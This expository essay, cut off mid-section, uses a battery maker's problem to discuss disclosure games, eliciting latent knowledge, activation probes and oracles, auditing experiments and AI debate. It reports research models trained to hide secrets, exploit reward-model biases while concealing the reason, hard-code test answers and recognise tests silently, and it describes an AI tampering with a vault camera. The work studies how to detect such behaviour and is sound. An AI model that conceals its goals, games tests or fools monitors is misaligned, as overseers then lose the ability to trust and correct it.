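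A logical inductor can learn from a faster reasoner. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy begins to trust the others, even those whose proofs are far beyond him. Similarly, a logical inductor comes to believe a series of theorems well before the prover reaches them, if a fast program can generate the series.

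However, Hardy learned to trust the results that Ramanujan sent. To draw conclusions from what Ramanujan left out, he would have needed to learn some of the omitted results later. The battery maker would need the same feedback about the agent's omissions. And if the agent decides what to omit by a calculation too slow for any of the traders to run, the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting pattern of omissions.

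Logical induction is also no use to a firm with a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can work out in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each provable statement. They describe the running time as "abysmal" and know of no obvious way to direct the algorithm to one question, such as whether a charging schedule overheats the cell. Its value is theoretical, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one answer to how a bounded agent should assign probabilities to unproved statements.

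### Facing a much faster reasoner

Demski's impossibility result adds little to the battery maker's difficulties, because it requires an endless list of claims and applies equally to a speaker who is no faster than the listener. The finite version is more troubling, because a faster speaker can choose its reports by rules that are harder to reverse. The firm can still avoid this problem when it can state its question.

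The firm can ask the agent for a proof that no schedule overheats the cell, and treat a missing proof as bad news, without searching the 10^40 schedules or decoding the agent's choice of fifty. It could check such a proof even if it couldn't find one, especially with a computer. To interpret a missing proof, the firm only needs a rough idea of how often the agent can prove such statements when they are true. Suppose the firm thinks the statement is 70% likely to be true, based on similar cells, and that the agent would have a 90% chance of proving it if it were true. If no proof arrives, the probability that the statement is true drops to 19%. If the agent's chance of proving it were only 20%, the probability would drop only to 65%.

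When the firm has asked a question, a more capable agent's silence is therefore more informative, just as silence in Dye's model is more informative when the agent is more likely to have a test. The firm still has to judge the agent's ability correctly. Some true statements have no proof that anyone could find in time, so a firm that expects too much of its agent will reject safe cells.

This approach covers only the questions the firm thinks to ask. Suppose a schedule keeps the cell cool but slowly cracks the coating. The engineers know what cracking is, and they would see it if they simulated that schedule. But they asked only about overheating, and the agent can answer that question with a valid proof.

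## Eliciting latent knowledge instead of inferring it from silence

An agent that can predict how a coating will hold up over five years must be using the slow reaction somewhere in its calculations, even if its reports never mention the reaction. A trained model's *latent knowledge* is the information it uses in its predictions, whether or not it reports that information. If the battery maker could read this knowledge directly, it wouldn't have to guess how many tests the agent ran or work out what a missing test implies.

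In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this hope into a research problem. They ask how to train an AI system to answer questions with what it has worked out, even when people would believe something else. They don't solve the problem, but for each training method they consider, they look for a case in which it would fail. The hardest cases involve facts that nobody has imagined.

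### The vault and its two possible reporters

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery using a *predictor*, which takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries it out. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for the plan whose video they would rate highest.

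Many plans are too complicated for anyone to understand, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake therefore rates as highly as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras would help, but a good enough search might find a plan that looks good on all of them.

The predictor, however, has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. So Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a much weaker AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when people can no longer tell what the answer is.

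To see how this could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for each dependence. Given some observations, it determines how likely each value of every other variable is. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". Two very different reporters would then do well in training:

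- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the point where the predictor has placed the diamond and reports which of the person's categories that point falls in.
- The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the videos, and calculates what a person who saw them would conclude.

People are right about the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people label even a few cases wrongly, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes. When a plan fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

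Christiano and colleagues admit that real networks don't contain tidy Bayes nets, but they argue that a training method meant to work however the predictor reasons must at least work in this simple case. This standard is demanding because one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method that might usually succeed. They even find it plausible that the simple method would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene, but they have no argument that it would.

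### An attack that nobody could have labelled

The obvious remedy is better training data, which a person could create by running the vault, trying to fool colleagues, and then labeling the case truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one of them, while the observers check three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observers gets this case wrong and scores lower.

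A better simulator would answer correctly, because it would answer as a person would after checking all hundred weaknesses. This fixes errors that people make by overlooking something they could have thought of, as the detective did with the quiet dog, but not errors they could avoid only with concepts that nobody has. Suppose the vault's AI discovers that physics no human understands lets transistors corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, and it uses this to tamper with the camera. The better simulator would still answer that the diamond is safe. Training couldn't have corrected it, because no human operator could have planned such an attack and then labelled it.

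The same problem arises with the slow reaction. The battery maker could train a reporter on a thousand coatings whose failures its engineers understand, but either kind of reporter would pass.

Christiano and colleagues next suppose that AI assistants teach people the missing physics. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and amplification, which breaks a hard question into parts that people can check. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that these methods work perfectly, but still conclude that the methods don't solve the problem in the worst case.

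Their reason is that the predictor and the assistants learn in different ways. The predictor learns by *gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The assistants have to extend human understanding through changes that people can follow, as science does. These two methods may not reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computing power. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing power to train than a system that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. Explaining everything the predictor uses may therefore take the assistants many times the computing power used to train the predictor.

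This objection assumes a limited budget. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training the predictor, because they expect developers to skip anything much more expensive. A battery maker with a single coating to check might be willing to pay ten times as much. Christiano and colleagues also concede that someone might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can.

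People could skip the science and adopt the predictor's own Bayes net, or whichever net predicts best. The last and hardest counterexample, *ontology mismatch*, is that the best net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted that net would predict the video very well but couldn't tell from the net whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts society without reference to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messier cases, in which a model's internal workings don't correspond to anything people would recognize as a concept.

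Ontology mismatch goes further than unawareness as economists model it. In the example of the four kinds of merchandise, the seller's picture of the goods is the buyer's plus one feature, so a certificate can reveal that feature to the buyer. An agent with a mismatched ontology might predict a cell's voltage years ahead without representing anything like "additive" or "reaction". It would then have no missing feature to show the firm, even though its predictions would still depend on the hazard.

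### Looking for a penalty that only the human simulator pays

If we can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, training could perhaps favor the direct translator by penalizing complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not, so the human simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough.

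Another idea is to reward reporters that can answer early in the predictor's calculation, before it has worked out what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a careful robber first makes sure that the camera will always show a diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody could find out. What people will believe is then settled before the robber decides whether to steal, so a reporter rewarded for answering early can answer "safe" at that point.

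In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000 each for handling every counterexample published by then. The judges then looked for new counterexamples.

One of the winning ideas was to require smooth answers, which training could do by penalizing sudden changes. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two video frames. The direct translator's answers barely change between attempts, while the human simulator's answer flips as soon as the screen goes up too fast to see. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting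 the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly but greatly changes what that state represents, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

In 2021, Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution. None of these counterexamples proves that it is unsolvable, and several work only if the predictor has rather special properties.

### How the vault differs from a disclosure game

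The vault has a counterpart for most parts of a disclosure game:

| In a disclosure game | In the vault |
|---|---|
| The advisor's evidence endowment | The predictor's internal state |
| The evidence that the advisor shows | The predicted video |
| What the receiver has conceived of | The variables in the person's Bayes net |
| What the receiver concludes from the evidence shown | The human simulator's answer |
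| What the receiver should conclude from the whole endowment | The direct translator's answer |

Unlike a human simulator, an advisor in a disclosure game never states anything false, though it withholds facts for its own benefit. The simulator gives false answers, but not for any benefit, since it is just one of the functions that fit the training data.

Skeptical inference can't help with such a reporter because it draws conclusions from silence, and the reporter always answers. It also relies on changing an advisor's incentives. An agent with an 800-cycle coating, for example, shows its test to escape the firm's suspicion. But training has already fixed the reporter's answers, so suspicion can't change them.

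A human simulator's errors also have no fixed direction, since it is wrong wherever people would be, whether too hopeful or too gloomy. The bias comes from searching for plans that look good. Suppose the battery maker's system searches 1,000 candidate coatings for the one with the best predicted test results. Twenty of them have the slow reaction, which raises early results by two standard deviations. If results otherwise follow the same bell curve, the winner will be one of those twenty about 84% of the time, although they make up only 2% of the candidates. A human simulator asked about the winner would answer that it is safe, because its test results look excellent.

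With a direct translator, the firm wouldn't need to know how likely the agent was to hold a given fact (premise 4), what a silence implied (premise 5) or whether the agent could have proved its case (premise 6). It would depend entirely on premise 1, that what it hears is true. In a disclosure game the firm can check this by rerunning a test, but it can't check a reporter's answers in the cases where it needs them most.

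The firm would also get only the knowledge that the agent uses. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, but their informal criteria include that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and helps the model predict well. If the agent was trained only to predict six-month tests, and the reaction has no effect in that time, there may be nothing for a reporter to translate.

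### Asking only about outcomes

Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to *narrow elicitation*. They want true answers to questions that people already understand, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", where anyone who knew what had happened would agree on the answer. The reporter doesn't have to explain the transistor attack, or even mention transistors.

This helps the battery maker a great deal, because it could ask, "Will the cell still hold 80% of its charge after eight years in our electrolyte?" A direct translator would answer no, and the firm would reject the coating without ever hearing of the reaction. Premise 3 required a list of the facts the agent might know, which grows with the agent's knowledge of chemistry. For narrow elicitation, the firm needs a list of the outcomes it cares about, which it can largely write itself, and one broad question covers many causes. Engineers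 who asked only about overheating missed the schedule that slowly cracks the coating, but a question about capacity after eight years would have caught it if the cracks reduce capacity.

Christiano and colleagues discuss several borderline cases that show the limits of narrow elicitation. In one, someone asks Bob for a random number and he replies "7", but tiny machines in his brain have influenced the choice. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as the explanation, because people have no better model of why anyone says 7. But if someone asks Bob for the capital of France and a machine in his brain produces the word "Paris", the explanation that he learned it at school would be plainly false.

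In another, the people asking the questions believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, while the AI's predictions rely on viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should answer that there was miasma, since the word refers to something real that makes people fall ill together, but if someone poisoned the guests one by one, it should answer that there wasn't. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries here are fuzzy.

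They also concede that narrow elicitation can't distinguish "noise in the environment" from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". It can reveal that people who look happy on camera are dead. But if a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advertisement that will lead a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, narrow elicitation can't reveal that effect. Each step in the viewer's change of mind looks normal, and the viewer would put the rest down to chance.

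The battery maker could face the same problem. Suppose several coatings would last eight years, and the agent recommends the one that will eventually leave the firm dependent on a single supplier, through a chain of events nobody at the firm could follow. Every question about the battery gets a true and favourable answer. The firm could also ask about its suppliers, but it might not think to do so.

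Christiano and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if the viewer had seen a different advertisement. The viewer might have seen any of a thousand and had no reason to prefer one to another. In nearly all of those cases, the viewer wouldn't have come to love paperclips, which suggests that something is wrong with the one case where they did. But unusual circumstances aren't always suspect. Ordinary air is also unusual among possible atmospheres, and people might slowly lose their minds in most of the others. The method, which Christiano and colleagues call their best guess, also requires an AI that can answer questions about events that never happened.

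### Secrets that the experimenters planted

Experiments have tested whether anyone can read knowledge out of a real model. Most use *activations*, the numbers a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. For the battery maker, it matters whether the investigators knew what to look for, and whether the model held anything they couldn't have understood.

In an early test in 2023, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted *probes*, simple formulas that use a model's activations to classify statements as true or false. By their measure, the best probe recovered 89% of the knowledge missing from the false answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. The second figure gives some hope that a reporter trained on easy cases will also work on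 hard ones. But the researchers knew every answer, and the hard questions were only longer or more obscure versions of the easy ones.

In later experiments, described in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. One gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, but refused to reveal them. The third answered as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing. A separate, smaller model, the auditor, tried to guess each secret.

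The most effective method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method and a similar one uncovered the hidden instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though they did much worse with the secret word. Reading activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without using its secret, which leaves little for the auditor to find. A firm that reads an agent's activations has the same difficulty, since it needs to read them while the reaction is affecting the agent's computation.

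The auditor also had a lot of help. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was the user's gender, it had only two answers to choose from.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something closer to the reporter in the vault. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. They trained one on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive, then tested it on models with hidden information that were not part of its training. It named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations, and recovered the hidden instructions 59% of the time, against 52%.

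An investigator had to ask the oracle for the secret word, so they had to know there was one. In another test, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training and asked it an open question about what was happening. Its answers usually contained enough information for an investigating agent to identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice. But the oracle also guessed wrong quite often, and its answers didn't indicate how sure it was.

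### Whose knowledge is the reporter reporting?

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an activation oracle can also seem to reveal a model's latent knowledge when it is only reconstructing the text the model was processing and answering from that text. This makes oracles hard to evaluate, and their vague and invented answers make them hard to use.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether access to a model's activations helps answer questions that earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work, such as which currency a country uses. They gave one copy of a language model the activations and another copy only the original text. With the Llama model they tested, both copies answered 64% of the questions correctly. With a second model, Ministral, the copy without activations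 answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for the copy with them.

They then used questions on which the two models' knowledge differed. The describing model often answered from its own knowledge and attributed the answer to the other model. This is very close to the human simulator, because in both cases the reporter interprets the observations using knowledge that isn't the predictor's and produces a plausible answer. A battery maker that used such a reporter would learn what the reporter's own knowledge of chemistry implied about the coating.

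Oracles can still read some knowledge from a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a text that contained only a person's name, so the text alone couldn't have supplied the answers. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained model, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

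### Descriptions that nobody asked for

All these methods need a question, or training examples whose answers people know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither. One model turns an activation into a short written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together and reward them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry the information needed to rebuild it. At the end of training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

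The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, or another foreign language, to people who had written in English. Its descriptions showed the model representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before anything in the conversation suggested it. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the replies in the original language, and they later found such training data. They had not listed this fault in advance, though they understood it as soon as they saw it, and they remark that it is hard to imagine what question to an activation oracle would have revealed it.

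Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI models' answers. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason. An AI auditor that could read the descriptions found the root cause without being told what to look for. It did so without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the researchers had chosen to read the layer where earlier work had located the model's representation of these biases. Descriptions from a later layer never mentioned the scoring systems.

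The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred over several neighbouring words rather than appearing once. The researchers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's beliefs this way, because nobody can observe what the model really believed. In ten of sixteen safety and capability tests, the descriptions suggested more than 5% of the time that the model had recognized a test, and in seven of those ten the model never said so. This measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic. It also rose and fell as expected when they altered the model's activations to make it more or less inclined to think it was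 in a test.

The Alignment Research Center had considered much the same idea in 2022. Many contestants had proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped another AI guess the predictor's activations. The judges objected that the reporter and the other AI could develop a code. If people didn't know the answer to a question, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter could choose its answer to pass on unrelated information.

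Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code and found little sign of one. The second model could still rebuild the activations almost as well after they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. But they did find a mild version of what the judges feared. Deleting a false claim related to the text worsened the rebuilt activation more, on average, than deleting an unrelated false claim. So some false statements carried real information that the second model could use but a human reader would misread.

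The same could happen with the slow reaction. If chemists have no word for the mechanism, the description might use the nearest familiar idea, such as "corrosion" or "moisture damage". The second model could learn what the word stood for, but the engineers would test for moisture, find none and approve the coating. The reaction might also fall within the 20% to 40% of the variation that the descriptions don't capture. Still, even a wrong word might help if it made the engineers wonder why moisture kept appearing in a report about a dry cell.

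### Finding a hypothesis

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of investigators who didn't know what they were looking for. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests or a habit of becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

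The investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read activations helped with some models and hurt with others, and none matched the best text-only tools. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

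One method meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It shifted a model's activations in the direction associated with honest answers. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. Like the human simulator, the models gave false answers without any reason to mislead.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that it was easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. In one case, the investigator had summaries that plainly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but it concluded that the model was flattering the user. In another, the model secretly faked solutions by writing the expected answers into its code. The activations pointed to the test cases used in programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about programming and never thought of hard-coded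 answers.

The investigator already had the concepts of flattery, enthusiasm and cheating, so these behaviours should have been far easier for it to think of than a reaction unknown to chemistry. The researchers had to choose behaviours they could describe in order to plant them and mark the guesses. The same is true of the secret words, the encoded instructions and the invented study.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving the auditor less understanding than the experimenter has. Cywiński and colleagues partly did this with the hidden instructions by choosing an auditor too weak to decode Base64. But they told it that the model was following an encoded instruction, and the instructions were as simple as "reply in Polish". A stricter test would use an auditor that lacked the concept it needed and wasn't told that anything was hidden.

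## Whether advisors with opposed interests expose each other's omissions

The battery maker could consult a second advisor that has a reason to look for faults in the new coating. Suppose the supplier of its existing coating also has an AI research agent. That agent's goal is to get the battery maker to reject the new coating, so it will report the slow reaction if it knows about it. The engineers then only have to recognise that the reaction matters when they are told about it, which is much easier than thinking of it in advance.

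Milgrom and Roberts proved a result of this kind in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), which also contains the single-seller model. The result requires very little of the receiver.

### What the result requires

The receiver makes the decision it would make with full information if, whenever it would otherwise decide differently, there is an advisor who

- knows the relevant facts,
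- strictly prefers the full-information decision to the one the receiver would otherwise make, and
- can prove those facts alone and at no cost, so that the receiver then decides correctly.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) show in *Competition in Persuasion* that all the information is revealed if, in every state, some advisor wants that state known. Suppose the receiver decided wrongly in equilibrium. Some advisor could then get a decision it preferred by revealing the facts, so this would not be an equilibrium.

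This proof doesn't depend on how the receiver interprets silence. It holds even if the receiver is gullible, misjudges how much evidence the advisors hold, and can't name a single fact they might be hiding. The proof therefore doesn't need premises 3, 4 or 5.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study a yes-or-no choice, the setting where unraveling was fragile. With one advisor who leans toward yes, the receiver may choose yes when the advisor wants yes but a fully informed receiver would choose no. Adding an equally informed advisor who leans toward no removes these mistakes in every equilibrium.

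Suppose again that the battery maker earns $1 million if it adopts a safe coating and loses $9 million if it adopts one with the slow reaction. The coating's agent always wants the firm to adopt, and the rival always wants it to refuse. The table shows the outcomes for a trusting firm, which adopts unless someone gives it a reason not to, and a suspicious firm, which refuses unless someone proves the coating safe.

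| | The coating is safe | The coating has the slow reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting firm | Adopts, correctly | Would adopt, but the rival proves the reaction and the firm refuses |
| Suspicious firm | Would refuse, unless the coating's agent can prove the coating safe | Refuses, correctly |

Both firms always decide correctly in theory, but the suspicious firm has a practical problem, because nobody can prove that a coating is free of every hazard the firm hasn't thought of. The trusting firm needs only proof that one particular reaction occurs, which an aged cell might provide. A firm whose only advisor has a stake in the decision has to be suspicious, but a firm that also hears from a capable opponent may do better to adopt the coating by default and let the opponent object.

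*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) also finds that advisors need to be able to prove surprisingly little when the receiver knows that the advisors' preferences conflict, even if it knows nothing else about what they want.

But the conflict has to cover every mistake the receiver might make. Suppose a third company sells a better coating than either agent does, and both agents know it. Although they are competing for the contract, neither will tell the firm. The agent the firm would otherwise choose stands to lose the contract, and the rival loses it either way.

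### How much a rival's silence is worth

The trusting firm doesn't have to know how good the rival is, but its profits depend on the rival's ability. Take the firm that started with a 50% chance that the coating was safe, 10% that it had a hazard the firm could name, and 40% for the catch-all. A favourable dossier left it only 55% sure the coating was safe.

Now let *r* be the chance that the rival would expose an unimagined hazard if there were one. If the rival examines the coating and reports none, the probability that the coating is safe becomes

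(0.50 × 0.9) / (0.50 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.9 × (1 − *r*)).

This is 70% when *r* is 0.5 and 91% when *r* is 0.9. The firm needs 90% to adopt the coating, so it needs a rival that would expose about eight in nine unimagined hazards. More favourable tests from the coating's own agent could not have raised the probability that far. Although the firm has never heard of the slow reaction, it can draw a conclusion from the fact that a motivated and knowledgeable rival found nothing to complain about. But it has to estimate *r*, which depends on whether the rival meets all three conditions above.

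### Raising an issue that nobody has thought of

Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, model election campaigns in which rival candidates can raise issues that voters haven't thought about. Voters are also unsure where the candidates stand. A candidate's message mentions some issues and gives some information about the candidate's own position on them, which may be vague but not false. Each voter picks the candidate whose positions seem closest to their own, counting only the issues that have come up.

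If candidates can send different messages to different voters, the election turns out as if every voter had thought of every issue and knew every candidate's position. Schipper and Woo find that competition is essential to this result when voters are unaware of some issues, but unnecessary when they are merely uncertain about positions. If voters are only uncertain, their skepticism would lead even a single candidate to disclose everything, as it does a single seller. But skepticism can't make a voter think of a new issue, so a rival has to mention it.

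A small example shows why targeting matters. Suppose candidate A is at 0 and candidate B is at 1 on both taxes and water policy, and no voter has thought about water. One group of voters is at 0.4 on taxes and 1 on water. These voters prefer A on taxes alone but are much closer to B on both issues together, so B gains by privately telling them about water. Another group, at 0.6 on taxes and 0 on water, would switch from B to A. If B had to raise the issue in public, B would win the first group and lose the second. If the groups are the same size, neither candidate gains from a public message, and both groups may keep voting for the candidate they would reject if they considered water.

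When a monopolist was the only advisor, it could use targeted messages to discuss a hazard with customers who already knew of it, without revealing it to the others. Targeting helps the receiver when the advisor has a rival.

The result can break down if candidates can't target their messages or if voters can't reason well about what a candidate has left out. Schipper and Woo show that *negative campaigning*, in which candidates give information about their opponents' positions, restores the result for voters who reason poorly. Public messages are then enough in presidential elections, but parliamentary elections still require targeting. Negative campaigning matters because people in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure experiment often weren't skeptical enough about missing information. If a rival shows the firm what is wrong with the new coating, the firm doesn't have to infer it from what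 was left out.

A rival may not need proof to expose an omission. In the example of the four kinds of merchandise, merely mentioning the second feature cut the order for L* from 20 units to 10. The seller of L* had reason not to mention it, but a rival could do so in a one-line note. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) points out that the receiver can't neglect a dimension once someone has brought it up.

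But the same note also works against a good coating if its agent can't prove that the coating is safe. A rival could send the firm a thousand warnings about possible reactions, most of them baseless, and hide the real one, if there is one, among them. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages, which is a strong assumption when an agent can write a thousand warnings in a minute.

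When claims need not be true, Sanesi and Vaccari find that an opposed source is sure to help only if it would face a large enough penalty for misreporting. If misreporting carries no penalty, the receiver may ignore the second advisor, which then has no reason to say anything useful, and the receiver ends up no better off than with one. Where warnings can be tested, the battery maker could discourage baseless ones by charging the rival for each one that a test refutes.

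A mediator might collect new possibilities from several parties without relying on them to attack one another. Francetich and Schipper describe Pram and Schipper's (2025) auction among suppliers who have each thought of different possibilities. The suppliers submit bids, the mediator tells them all every consideration raised in the bids, and they revise their bids until none wants to add anything. The auction then picks an outcome that is efficient given everything any of them had thought of.

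### Whether the rival knows

In the competitive result, the rival has the same facts as the advisor it opposes, but most rivals don't. Kartik and colleagues study two senders whose evidence is independent given the true state, and each sender may have no evidence. If sending a message costs nothing, the second sender has no effect on what the first discloses, whether their interests agree or conflict. The receiver gains only what the second sender shows.

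If showing evidence is costly, adding a second sender makes the first disclose less. Suppose the first sender has a fairly good test result that would cost something to present. If it stays silent, the receiver's estimate will be lower than the first sender thinks is right. The second sender's report will, on average, move that estimate back toward the truth, so the first sender has less reason to pay to correct it. The receiver can lose more from this reduced disclosure than it gains from the second report, leaving it worse off with two opposed advisors than with one. If hiding evidence is costly instead, because of a fine for example, a second sender makes the first disclose more. A sender who hides evidence then hopes to leave the receiver with too high an estimate, which a second report would tend to lower.

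Rivals may also put less effort into gathering information. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* concludes that when experts must invest to acquire information, a receiver may prefer to ask only one of them, even if another with the opposite bias is available.

The easiest way to find a rival that knows what the agent knows is to run a second copy of the agent. A copy will have thought of the slow reaction if the original has. But it will also have missed any hazard the original missed, so it can't protect the firm from those, and it may well want the same things as the original. *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2019) studies experts who all have the same facts, which Hu and Sobel interpret as options the decision maker couldn't have used without being told. Full disclosure is always an equilibrium, because if one expert reveals everything, the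 others lose nothing by doing so too, but it is usually fragile. When the facts form a single ordered list, and no expert is ever exactly indifferent between two levels of disclosure, eliminating strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than an alternative leaves the outcome the experts like best.

Suppose there are ten facts, revealed in order, and each expert prefers to stop at a certain point. The decision maker then learns as much as the most forthcoming expert wants to reveal. If the agent would stop after the fourth fact, ten copies of it would also reveal only four, but adding an expert who would stop after the seventh would reveal three more.

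The battery maker could consult a rival agent from a different developer, which may sincerely oppose the first agent but know of only half the hazards that the first agent conceals. It could instead consult a copy of the first agent, which may know of all those hazards but disclose them only half the time. In both cases *r* is 0.5, and if the rival says nothing, the firm is 70% sure.

Relying on how many advisors agree can make things worse. Sanesi and Vaccari show that with three or more informed senders, there is a truthful equilibrium in which the receiver believes whatever all but one of them report. The equilibrium holds because a sender who lies alone can't change what the receiver believes. But if nine copies had all missed the reaction and one different model had found it, the same rule would lead the firm to ignore the only advisor that was right.

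### Whether the rival gains by showing it

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition reduces disclosure. Two companies each make a drug that works well for 20% of patients, and each can let patients find out whether its drug works for them. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if they think the better one is more than 50% likely to work. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, most patients learn that its drug won't work for them, so it sells to 20% and its competitor sells to 40%. Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so the patients learn nothing.

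If each company can reveal how well the *other's* drug works, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. So the battery maker should give the rival samples of the new coating and permission to publish what it finds, because a rival that can test only its own product isn't much use as a critic.

Opponents may also keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when senders speak in turn, each may stay silent because speaking would prompt the others to reveal something it would rather hide. Two AI agents might each know of a flaw in the other's coating. If a public quarrel would lead the firm to stop buying advice from AI agents, both have a reason not to mention the flaws.

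### Debate between AI systems

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two copies of a model to defeat each other, which gives each a rival with the same knowledge and an incentive to reveal it. The two systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. Since one wins exactly when the other loses, each should gain by pointing out what the other has left out. In one example, the systems advise someone on a holiday. One suggests Bali, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, a problem the traveller may not have thought of.

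The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can do only short calculations can settle the problems in the class NP with one advisor's help, because a "yes" answer to any of them has a short proof. By judging a debate between ideal players, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is thought to contain much harder problems. For example, suppose one agent claims that none of the 10^40 charging schedules overheats the cell. There may be no short proof of that, but if the claim is false, the agent's opponent only has to name one bad schedule, which the firm can simulate in moments.

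Their first experiment closely resembled a disclosure game. The judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't falsify them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters arguing for different digits chose them.

### When the honest side can't find the flaw

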